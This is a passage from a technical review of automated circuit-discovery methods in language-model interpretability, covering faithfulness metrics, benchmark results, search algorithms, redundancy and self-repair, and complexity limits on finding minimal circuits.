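where *m* is a difference in logits between the two prompts' answers, *N* is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. Each method supplies circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, and the benchmark draws a curve of faithfulness against size. It then computes two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better.

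The same circuits can score well on CPR and poorly on CMD. If a method's circuits all had a faithfulness of 1.5, its CPR would be 1.5, which is excellent, but its CMD would be 0.5, which is poor. Faithfulness goes above 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the indirect object circuit. CPR therefore suits a researcher who wants to know what helps the model succeed, while CMD is better for explaining everything the model does on the task.

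Both scores also give little weight to the smallest circuits. They average over the share of edges kept, so circuits with at most 2% of the edges account for only about 2% of the score. If a method's circuits failed completely at every size up to 1% but were perfect from 2% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.015, close to the best in the benchmark. Yet 1% of the edges in GPT-2 small is more than 300 edges, which is as many as anyone is likely to want to interpret.

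In the original comparison, EAP-IG had the best average on both scores. EAP and a learned mask came close on CMD, though the mask needed too much memory for the larger models. Circuits made of whole components did poorly, because including a component brings in all its outgoing edges.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from existing methods (EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning). Another calculated EAP-IG scores on repeated samples of the data, discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign, and chose among the rest by solving an optimisation problem. The third scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. The table gives some of the CMD results, where 0 is best and a dash means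 no result.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |
| Averaged scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | – |
| Stable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
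| Whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | – |

In these November 2025 results, no method does best on every test. Choosing stable edges gave some of the best CMD scores but did badly on multiple-choice questions with Llama. Averaging gave the best CPR on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, 2.43 compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, but the team submitted results for only the two smallest models. A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the right answer more than twice as strongly as the full model does, which a description of the model's mechanism should not do. The competition did not compare the methods' compute use.

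Exact patching did much worse than EAP on Qwen, even though EAP only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of cutting many together.

Nobody knows the right edges in an ordinary model, so faithfulness cannot show directly whether a method has found them. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a model to contain a known circuit for the indirect object task and checked how well each method ranked that circuit's edges above the rest. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5. One version of EAP-IG scored 0.81, and exact patching scored 0.28.

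*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) also tested search methods against a known answer. It used a small graph neural network, which works on nodes and links instead of text, trained to compute shortest distances. Theory predicts that the best circuit for this task has ten parameters, and both EAP and EAP-IG found it among 18,240 edges. Picking the connections with the largest weights also found it, so this is an easy test, at least for a network whose training favoured having few large weights. The result gives little reason to expect the same success in a language model.

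### Training a policy to search

All the methods so far start a new search for each behaviour. Khadka's MechRL uses reinforcement learning to train a single search procedure, or policy, that can then be used on behaviours it was not trained on. Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small (four variations each of the indirect object, year comparison and docstring tasks) and tested it on seven others.

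For each behaviour, the policy starts from the 3,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. At each step it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. After each cut, the model runs once to measure the faithfulness *f* of what remains. The reward is the step's change in

$$w\left(1 - \frac{k}{3000}\right) - \lambda \max(0, \tau - f)$$

where *k* is the number of edges left and τ is a target for faithfulness. The policy earns more for each edge it removes, but it loses heavily if faithfulness falls below the target. Khadka runs the policy sixteen times and keeps the most faithful circuit.

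With no further training, the policy produced a circuit for gendered pronouns that scored 0.997 with 628 edges, and one for a simple syllogism that scored 0.826 with 1,175. After eighty more rounds of training on each behaviour, the pronoun circuit scored 0.995 with 390 edges and the syllogism circuit scored 0.920 with 290. A policy trained from scratch on each new behaviour, for more than twice as many rounds, produced circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large. The first policy had therefore learned something about pruning in its earlier training that carried over to the new behaviours.

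Between 30% and 50% of the edges the policy kept would not be in a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score alone. Removing these edges lowered faithfulness for nine of the ten behaviours Khadka examined.

However, MechRL does not yet beat the older methods at finding small circuits or saving computation. The table shows the number of edges needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, with the number of model runs in brackets. Choosing edges from existing EAP-IG scores needs no runs.

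| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing years | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Indirect object | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Gendered pronoun (new) | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 (2,422) |
| Simple syllogism (new) | 108 (7,682) | Not reached | 290 (2,446) |
| Naming capitals (new) | Not reached | Not reached | 0.89 with 650 (2,364) |

The MechRL figures for the new behaviours were measured after the extra training, whose runs the table leaves out. That training takes about 40,000 runs per behaviour, more than ACDC needs for any of the ten. Training the original policy took about 600,000 runs. Khadka says that the method saves no computation overall. Its contribution is to show that a search procedure can transfer.

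The initial selection of 3,000 edges limits what the policy can find. Khadka left out induction, the continuation of repeated text, because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required about 16,000 candidate edges, about half the edges in the model. This counts against the approach because induction is among the best-studied behaviours in the field.

### Many algorithms in one library

CircuitKIT, a software library by Seth and colleagues, brings together thirteen search algorithms. Ten belong to the EAP family. One of these, EAP-GP, replaces the straight path of EAP-IG with a path that adapts to the model. The other three are ACDC; IBCircuit, which learns a mask; and CD-T, which splits each internal value into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both forward through the model. IBCircuit and CD-T work without contrasting prompts. Seth and colleagues have tested six of the algorithms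 on several model families and the other seven only on the indirect object task in GPT-2.

They compared the six on that task. When they gave the parts outside the circuit values from the contrasting prompt, EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP all scored a perfect 1.00. When they set those parts to zero, the three methods scored 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22 respectively. CD-T scored 0.89 in the first test and 1.00 in the second, although none of its fifteen top-ranked components was among the fifteen heads they used for comparison from the hand-traced circuit. Twelve of CD-T's fifteen components were MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues had kept running throughout their analysis, so we can't tell from their list of heads whether CD-T was wrong.

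These circuits kept 70% of the model's components, which makes a high score much easier to get and leaves most of the model to explain. ACDC scored only 0.21 in the first test, but Seth and colleagues attribute this to how they converted its edges into a fixed number of components. ACDC also took 55 minutes, while the EAP methods took one to two and a half minutes.

### Searching a 70-billion-parameter model

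In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) make the largest claim for automated search. Their method builds an attribution graph whose nodes are learned features and whose edges show how strongly those features affect one another. It groups closely connected features into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones. A second neural network, trained on circuits that people have already identified, predicts which clusters are relevant, so the method searches only those. Finally, the method ablates individual features and drops the unnecessary ones.

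Uddin and colleagues report circuits for modular addition in six models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit had 49 features and preserved 97% of the model's accuracy. The search took 180 seconds, compared with 2,340 for ACDC. In Llama-70B, the circuit had 347 features and 8,923 connections and preserved 82% of the model's accuracy.

The paper's main efficiency claim is that its search takes on the order of *n*² log *n* steps for *n* features, compared with 2ⁿ for an exhaustive search. But ACDC and EAP don't search exhaustively either. ACDC tests each edge at most once, and the number of edges grows only with the square of the number of components. EAP needs the same few passes regardless of the number of edges. The paper acknowledges that attribution patching is faster than its own method, but reports that the resulting circuits preserve less of the behaviour, by 0.08 on average.

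The reported times and memory limits raise further doubts. One table lists a four-hour "exhaustive" search of GPT-2 small. Trying every subset of just 50 features at a million subsets per second would take about 36 years, so the search must have been much more limited. The run on Llama-70B is listed as 28,400 seconds (just under eight hours) in one table and 28.4 hours in another. The paper also reports that ACDC runs out of memory on Pythia-1.4B, yet *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC to extract circuits from that model.

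The results for large models fall short of the paper's own standard, which counts a circuit as sufficient only if it preserves more than 90% of accuracy. Both Llama circuits for modular addition miss this mark, as do all the circuits for natural-language tasks, at 74% to 88%. The percentages are also hard to interpret because the results tables don't give the full models' accuracy. Preserving 97% of an accuracy near zero would mean nothing, and Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 small answered none of their ordinary two-digit addition questions correctly.

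The method also leaves out attention, as Uddin and colleagues acknowledge, and its features miss 15% to 20% of the variation in the activity they are meant to describe. At most, the study shows that this kind of search can run on a 70-billion-parameter model and return a partial circuit.

### What people still have to supply

Every algorithm in this section needs someone to choose a behaviour first, and most also need pairs of prompts. The choice of pair limits what the search can find, as with the prompts about France and Italy. For subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet", but few behaviours allow such closely matched prompts.

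CircuitKIT can generate some of these pairs, for instance by swapping a person or place for another of the same type. The two prompts must usually have the same number of tokens so that the algorithm can compare them position by position. Seth and colleagues warn that these tools may find nothing to change in safety-related prompts, and recommend that users write the contrasting prompts themselves.

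Their own experiment on the refusal of harmful requests started with 334 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and discarded 69 because the lengths didn't match. EAP-IG then found a circuit containing 256 of the 364 components in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The circuit recovered 85% of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests. When the researchers set the other components to zero, their measure of refusal reversed, and the circuit favoured complying with harmful requests more strongly than the full model favoured complying with harmless ones. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same circuit, depending on the test.

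The researcher also chooses the metric and the size of the circuit, because neither the scores nor the algorithms determine where the circuit ends. Hanna and colleagues aimed for a circuit that used 1% to 2% of the edges and kept at least 85% of the model's performance, while Khadka set a separate target for each behaviour. Even with these choices fixed, repeated ACDC runs can return different circuits that perform equally well.

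An automated search returns a list of edges but doesn't explain what they do. Khadka states that his method automates "the search alone, not the interpretation". For the indirect object circuit, most of the insight came from experiments done after the search. A person can run such experiments on that circuit's 26 heads, but Uddin and colleagues concede that a circuit with 347 features and 8,923 connections may be too large for people to understand, even though it covers only part of how one model adds numbers.

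## Tests of whether the circuit found is the right one

A search method returns a circuit whether or not the model works that way. Nobody knows the right circuit in an ordinary language model, so researchers test the method on networks built with known circuits, or repeat the search on an ordinary model and check whether the results agree.

### Networks with known circuits

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Because the weights are compiled rather than trained, researchers can tell from the program exactly which connections the network uses. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC and two other search methods on a Tracr network that computes, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". None of the methods recovered the whole circuit.

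In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders traced this failure to the answer key. One edge runs from the input straight to an attention head, which uses it only for token positions. Positions don't change between inputs, so replacing the edge's value with one from a different input preserves this information, while setting it to zero destroys it. Conmy and colleagues had included the edge in the answer key, which is correct under zero ablation, but their search methods used values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues matched the answer key to the ablation used in the search, and adapted all three methods to work on edges, every method recovered the circuit perfectly. All three also perfectly recovered the circuit in a second Tracr network, which reverses a sequence.

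These perfect scores provide little evidence about language models. A compiled network has a handful of components, each with a job set by its program, and it doesn't need spare copies. Ordinary training can produce components that do several jobs, as well as several routes to the same answer.

InterpBench, a set of semi-synthetic transformers that Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, is a compromise between Tracr and ordinary models. Its networks learn their weights through training that pushes them to follow a prescribed circuit. The model with a known circuit in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues is of this type. On that model, EAP-IG ranked edges well but not perfectly, and exact patching did worse than guessing, so recovery is already much harder than in Tracr. Recovery may be harder still in an ordinary model, because InterpBench's training discourages components outside the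 prescribed circuit from affecting the output, which removes backup paths.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) object in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that benchmarks of this kind assume a task has a single correct circuit. The assumption holds for a network designed around one circuit. Repeated searches can help to show whether it holds for ordinary models.

### How the test changes the score

Researchers need a stable way to score circuits before they compare them. In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then re-tested the hand-traced circuit for the indirect object task, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%, changing one detail of the test at a time.

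| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Insert values from another sentence instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate heads outside the circuit only, ignoring token positions | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

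The last change can greatly alter the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose the full model scores "Mary" above the alternative by 4 logits in one sentence and by 0.1 in another, while the circuit does so by 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 1.75 out of 2.05, or 85%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 500%, gives about 288%.

Scores for single sentences also varied widely. For the indirect object circuit, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average by overshooting on some inputs and undershooting on others.

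Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation supplies that information and tests only the choice between names. They also recommend testing a circuit of edges by ablating edges. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating heads.

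*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures how much testing a circuit at source level instead of edge level can inflate its score. Suppose a head has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit includes one of them. An edge-level test keeps that edge and ablates the other 99. A source-level test, which most studies use, keeps all 100 because the head belongs to the circuit. For one set of edges in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher at source level than at edge level.

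### Repeating the search with different words

The main experiment in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether a search finds the same circuit when the task stays fixed and only the words change. In the copying task, the model sees a sequence of random words in which the first five appear again near the end, and it must supply the word that followed them the first time. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples for each condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

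The table measures overlap as the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's edges in a circuit | 31% | 12% | 4% | 9% | 3% |
| Overlap, same band | 80% | 59% | 45% | 48% | 39% |
| Overlap, different bands | 76% | 56% | 43% | 47% | 37% |
| Circuit accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions | 71% | 67% | 53% | 45% | 14% |
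| Benefit of band-specific edges on other bands, relative to their own | 81% | 93% | 96% | 94% | 97% |

In the largest model, two searches on words from the same frequency band agreed on only 39% of the edges. When the words came from different bands, the overlap was two percentage points lower. This small effect was statistically reliable in every model, so someone who looked only at structure might conclude that the models handle rare and common words with different circuits.

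In functional tests of the 1.4B model, however, edges that looked specific to rare words were almost as useful for common ones. Adding the edges that appeared for a single band to those found in all five conditions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by one point. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

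The researchers also patched the model's internal state between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This test uses the full model and doesn't depend on ACDC.

A negative result is convincing only if the tests could have found a difference, so the researchers built a case where one existed. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when it began with one symbol and to answer from a memorized table when it began with another. In six of these models, direct ablation showed that copying depended on attention heads and that recalling the table depended on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit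 on the other.

The evidence for a single mechanism is good, but it covers copying in one family of models. A smaller set of tests on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the 1.4B model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common ones, but circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words contained more edges. The method treats an edge as a single unit across all positions in the text, so it would miss differences in where the model uses that edge.

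### Circuits that share almost nothing

Chen, Jin and colleagues trained a mask over the edges of GPT-2 to find one circuit for the indirect object task, then trained a second mask to find a different circuit by penalizing reuse of the first circuit's edges. For each circuit, they set every edge outside it to zero and counted an answer as correct if the right name had a higher probability than the wrong one.

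The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each got every answer right. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. The paper describes this as close to chance, though two random sets of the same sizes would share only about 46. On eight other sets of prompts, covering grammar and completing Python documentation, pairs of circuits scored between 91% and 100% and overlapped by 5% to 11%.

Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of twenty circuits for the indirect object task, only 11 appeared in all twenty. The penalty was not the main cause of this low overlap, since twenty searches that differed only in their random starting points shared only 20 edges out of 6,560.

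Other search methods were unstable too. ACDC gave different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it tested the heads within a layer, and EAP gave different circuits when they changed only the names in the prompts.

The circuits found vary partly because more circuits qualify when they have to reproduce less of the model's output. Edge Pruning found circuits that overlapped by as little as 6% when the goal was only to get the name right. When the goal was to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. Components also overlapped much more than edges did, so the circuits differ mainly in how their components are connected.

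The paper's own completeness test gives a reason to doubt that the two circuits, A and B, are independent. When the researchers removed A and ran the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. But removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place. If B were a separate route that worked regardless of what else was running, the model should still have succeeded. Either the 96 edges they share are essential to both circuits, or B works only when the rest of the model is not running.

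Some shared edges do seem to matter a lot. Among the 11 common edges, Chen, Jin and colleagues found three that on their own produced the right name 86.7% of the time. They form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to one attention head in a late layer, then to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the extra damage from removing a second means that these edges also serve other routes.

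When the researchers excluded all three edges, they found no circuit for the whole task with more than 80% accuracy, but they found sparse circuits without the three edges after splitting the task by which name came first. The claim that nothing is indispensable is therefore better supported for single edges than for the three together.

Wang and colleagues had classed the head in this chain as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of names it attends to. With its other inputs set to zero, the head may spread its attention evenly over the sentence and lower the logit of every name. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "John" would be lowered more, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. If this is what happens, the three edges solve the task by a shortcut made possible by setting everything else to zero. A circuit's success in isolation does not show that the full model relies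 on it in the same way.

### Why searches disagree

Much of this disagreement may come from duplicate edges. Suppose a model gives the right answer if either edge A or edge B carries a signal, and both do. A greedy search such as ACDC keeps whichever of the two it tests last.

| Order of testing | First cut | Second cut | Circuit returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A goes, answer unchanged | B stays, or the answer is lost | B |
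| B, then A | B goes, answer unchanged | A stays, or the answer is lost | A |

Both circuits are faithful and minimal but incomplete. A task that needs *k* independent pairs like this has 2ᵏ minimal circuits, so two pairs give four circuits and 20 pairs give more than a million.

The same arithmetic predicts the results of repeated searches. Suppose each search picks one edge at random from each of *k* pairs. Two searches will agree on about half the pairs, so they will share about *k*/2 of the roughly 3*k*/2 edges that appear in either, an overlap of about one third. The overlap in Pythia-1.4B was a little higher. Twenty searches would all pick the same edge from a given pair only about once in 500,000 times, so almost no edge would appear in every circuit. But in any five searches, one edge from each pair must appear at least three times, so the edges found by a majority would always form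 a working circuit.

Real circuits are less tidy than matched pairs, but the example shows that the two main findings of 2026 can both be true of the same model. Chen, Jin and colleagues found that almost no edges remain common to all circuits as more searches are run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the edges common to most circuits keep almost all of the circuits' accuracy. But in the largest model it tested, the edges common to all five conditions kept only 14% of that accuracy.

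The two papers, which share an author, Jingcheng Niu, differ more in interpretation. Chen, Jin and colleagues treat each set of edges as a separate mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats different sets as versions of one mechanism if they work on each other's inputs and the model's internal states are interchangeable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* compares circuits by their edges and accuracy, which cannot show whether two circuits compute the same intermediate steps. The low overlap is good evidence that a single search doesn't identify a unique set of edges, but weak evidence that GPT-2 has many different ways of choosing the name.

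It is also uncertain whether the alternative routes operate side by side in normal use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* separates three possible sources of variation: an unstable search, several equally good minimal circuits, and several independent routes in the model itself. It finds direct support for the first two and reports that its results are consistent with the third but do not establish it.

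### Self-repair

In the example above, A and B are both active from the start. A model can also have backup components, such as the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found, which do little until something else fails. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect. When they ablated an important attention layer, later parts of the model contributed more and made up for some of the loss.

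Self-repair makes ablation understate what a component normally does. If a head adds 3 to the right answer's logit and a backup adds 2.5 once the head is removed, ablation lowers the logit by only 0.5. Self-repair also matters for safety, because an auditor could disable the circuit behind a harmful behaviour and the behaviour might continue through a backup that the search had missed.

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that their circuits are different because they are already active in normal operation, but their method makes this hard to establish. Running one of the two circuits alone sets more than 96% of the model's edges to zero. This disturbs the model much more than removing a head does, and it could activate dormant routes.

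### Finding both halves of a redundant pair

Testing every combination of edges would reveal every backup but take far too long. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose searching in two directions. The usual direction, noising, starts with the original prompt and replaces values with those from the contrasting prompt. Denoising starts with the contrasting prompt and restores the original values. The two give different results depending on how a component combines its inputs.

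| How the inputs combine | Noising one edge | Denoising one edge |
|---|---|---|
| AND (all are needed) | Signal lost | No change |
| OR (one is enough) | No change | Signal restored |
| Additive (each contributes) | Signal weaker | Signal partly restored |

The method searches for edges by both noising and denoising. It labels edges found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as additive.

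Chen, Zhu and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small on three tasks, using ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning. They checked the labels by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one OR edge had little effect, while removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two. In the indirect object circuit, OR edges almost always came from heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND edges usually came from heads with different functions.

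For a given number of edges, removing the combined circuit hurt performance on the task more than removing a circuit found by noising alone, so the combined circuit had captured more of the backups. The two circuits were about equally faithful. Results also varied less between runs with the combined method, though only slightly for ACDC. With 1,000-edge circuits for the indirect object task, the average number of edges on which two runs disagreed fell by about 22 for ACDC and 90 for Edge Pruning.

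The labels are less reliable than the improvement in completeness. In the A OR B example, noising with ACDC keeps only B, while denoising keeps both edges. Taken literally, the rule would label A as OR and B as additive, although their roles are identical. The labels also depend on giving both searches a similar number of edges. The scheme has no category for other combinations, such as a component that responds when exactly one of two inputs is active.

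### Testing the explanation as well as the edges

Even if a circuit contains the right edges, the explanation of what they do may be wrong. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the explanation. The researcher states what information each part of the circuit passes on, then replaces that part's value with its value on another input that should be equivalent under that explanation. Parts that supposedly don't matter receive values from arbitrary inputs. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

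Suppose a researcher proposes that an attention head passes on only the position of a repeated name. To test this, the researcher could replace the head's output with its output on a sentence that has different names in the same arrangement. If the model's answers got worse, the head must carry something else as well.

Causal scrubbing can also reveal a backup that the explanation omits. Suppose A and B are both on for half the inputs and both off for the rest, and the explanation includes only A. The test then gives B a value from a random input. When A is on, the output is right whatever B's value. When A is off, B is on half the time and turns the output on, so the model errs on a quarter of all inputs. This shows that B matters. A faithfulness test that used only inputs with A on would have missed this.

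The full version of the test treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which Miller and colleagues say often makes the full test impractical. They left it out of their own experiments.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A method may also find structure where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that appeared to track the people's emotions. They had deliberately not corrected for making thousands of statistical comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem.

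The paper's demonstration uses BERT, an older language model, with all its weights set at random. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and, without correcting for multiple comparisons, found several internal values that correlated with whether a review was positive. A simple classifier trained on the internal values also predicted sentiment better than chance. The random network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its internal values still reflected which words were in each sentence, and a classifier can use that information to predict sentiment.

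This demonstration does not involve circuits, but the paper cites Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found circuits that met the usual criteria in small random networks. The risk in large models probably depends on the search method. A learned mask has tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, and training them on task accuracy could produce a way of doing the task that the model never uses. Running the same search on GPT-2 with random weights would show how much of the success comes from the mask.

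The paper proposes treating a circuit as a statistical estimate. Researchers should say which questions about the model the circuit is meant to answer, which kinds of circuit they allow, and how they measure error. The quality of a candidate *e* is then its average error over the questions:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D(\text{model's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\right]$$

Here μ is the chosen distribution of questions *q*, and *D* measures the gap between the two answers. If several candidates tie for the lowest error, the researcher cannot use the data to choose between them and should report them all.

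In the A OR B example, suppose the only test is whether the circuit works when everything outside it is ablated. Then A alone, B alone, and A with B all have zero error. Adding a test that cuts A rules out A alone, which wrongly predicts that the answer will be lost. Cutting B rules out B alone for the same reason, and only the complete circuit remains. Preferring the smallest circuit would not have identified the complete one, because A and B are the same size.

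Random networks can also serve as a baseline. The researcher runs the whole search on, say, 20 networks with the same architecture and random weights. If none scores as well as the trained model, the chance of such a result arising without any learned mechanism is at most 1 in 21 (just under 5%). Partly random networks, or networks from an early stage of training, provide a stricter comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing the random-network test a low bar.

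Three other controls help to check a circuit, though none can show that it is the only one. Comparing the circuit with random sets of edges in the trained model shows whether the search did better than chance. All 75 copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* beat 100 such sets. Testing circuits on each other's inputs shows whether a difference in structure affects performance. Running the tests on a network with two known routes shows whether they can detect a real difference.

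Repeated searches can at least show which edges are stable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that a majority find. The majority rule removes noise, but in the example of matched pairs it also discards every backup. Someone who needs a complete circuit would do better to keep every edge that any search finds and then test the doubtful ones. With three random searches, this would still miss a quarter of the backups, and with five about 6%. Finding the 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, for one simple task in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

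## Mathematical results on what can be found and guaranteed

Repeating a search can show that the circuits it finds are unstable, but not whether a better search would find a single right answer. Since 2024, researchers have studied this question mathematically. They have proved how hard some versions of circuit search are, counted the explanations that fit very small networks, and found ways to prove facts about a circuit that experiments can only check by sampling.

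### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how fast the computation needed to find a circuit grows with network size, regardless of the algorithm. They studied MLPs and treated a circuit as a set of neurons. In one of their basic problems, an algorithm takes a network, one input and a number *u*. It must find a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the full network on that input, or report that none exists.

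Checking one candidate circuit on a given input takes a single run, but a network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ candidate subsets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this search is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case in time polynomial in the network's size could be adapted to solve many problems in scheduling, routing and logic for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Finding a circuit that matches the model on every possible input is harder still, because checking one candidate may require testing every input.

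Relaxing the problem often doesn't help. Finding circuits stays hard even in shallow networks. For many of the problems studied, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one that is correct with high probability, unless standard conjectures are false.

Some simpler problems can be solved quickly. A researcher can find the neurons that respond to a concept in a given set of inputs by running the network on those inputs and reading the activations. She can also find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which works but contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. To do this, she puts the neurons in any order and removes the first half. If the rest still works, she removes more, and if not, she puts some back. With 1,000 neurons, about ten tests are enough to find a point where removing the next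 neuron breaks the circuit. The circuit may still contain many useless neurons. If the first neuron in the order is indispensable, for example, the procedure returns the whole network.

The hardness results concern the worst case. These proofs typically construct networks whose weights encode another hard problem, so that finding the circuit would solve that problem. Training may never produce such networks, and trained networks may have regularities that make the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues chose worst-case analysis because researchers know little about what those regularities might be. They also cite the failures of existing search methods as a sign that real networks are hard cases, but a method can fail for other reasons, such as poorly chosen prompts.

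If the usual conjectures in complexity theory hold, no method can quickly find the smallest circuit in every network. To guarantee both speed and the smallest circuit for a particular trained network, a method's designers would have to identify a property of trained networks that makes the problem easy and show that this network has it.

Listing every circuit is at least as hard as finding one. A list of all the circuits with at most *u* neurons would immediately show whether any exist, so no algorithm can produce the list quickly in every case. The list can also be exponentially long when a network has many duplicate parts. But an auditor doesn't particularly need the smallest circuit, and the theorems don't rule out finding a slightly larger one in a typical trained network.

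### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Even with unlimited computing time, a search could find more than one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

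One study ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that got every answer right. For each circuit, it then looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates while staying consistent with the activations from layer to layer. It found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

A single neuron can have several interpretations because its activation isn't limited to two values. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, giving 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if a researcher counts every value above 0.5 as "on", but an AND gate if she counts only values above 1.5.

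The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. They tried two of the 56 XOR formulas short enough for this network. Both formulas had perfect matches, 159 in total.

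When the researchers repeated the experiment with various logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. The circuit-first figures are undercounts because the researchers skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

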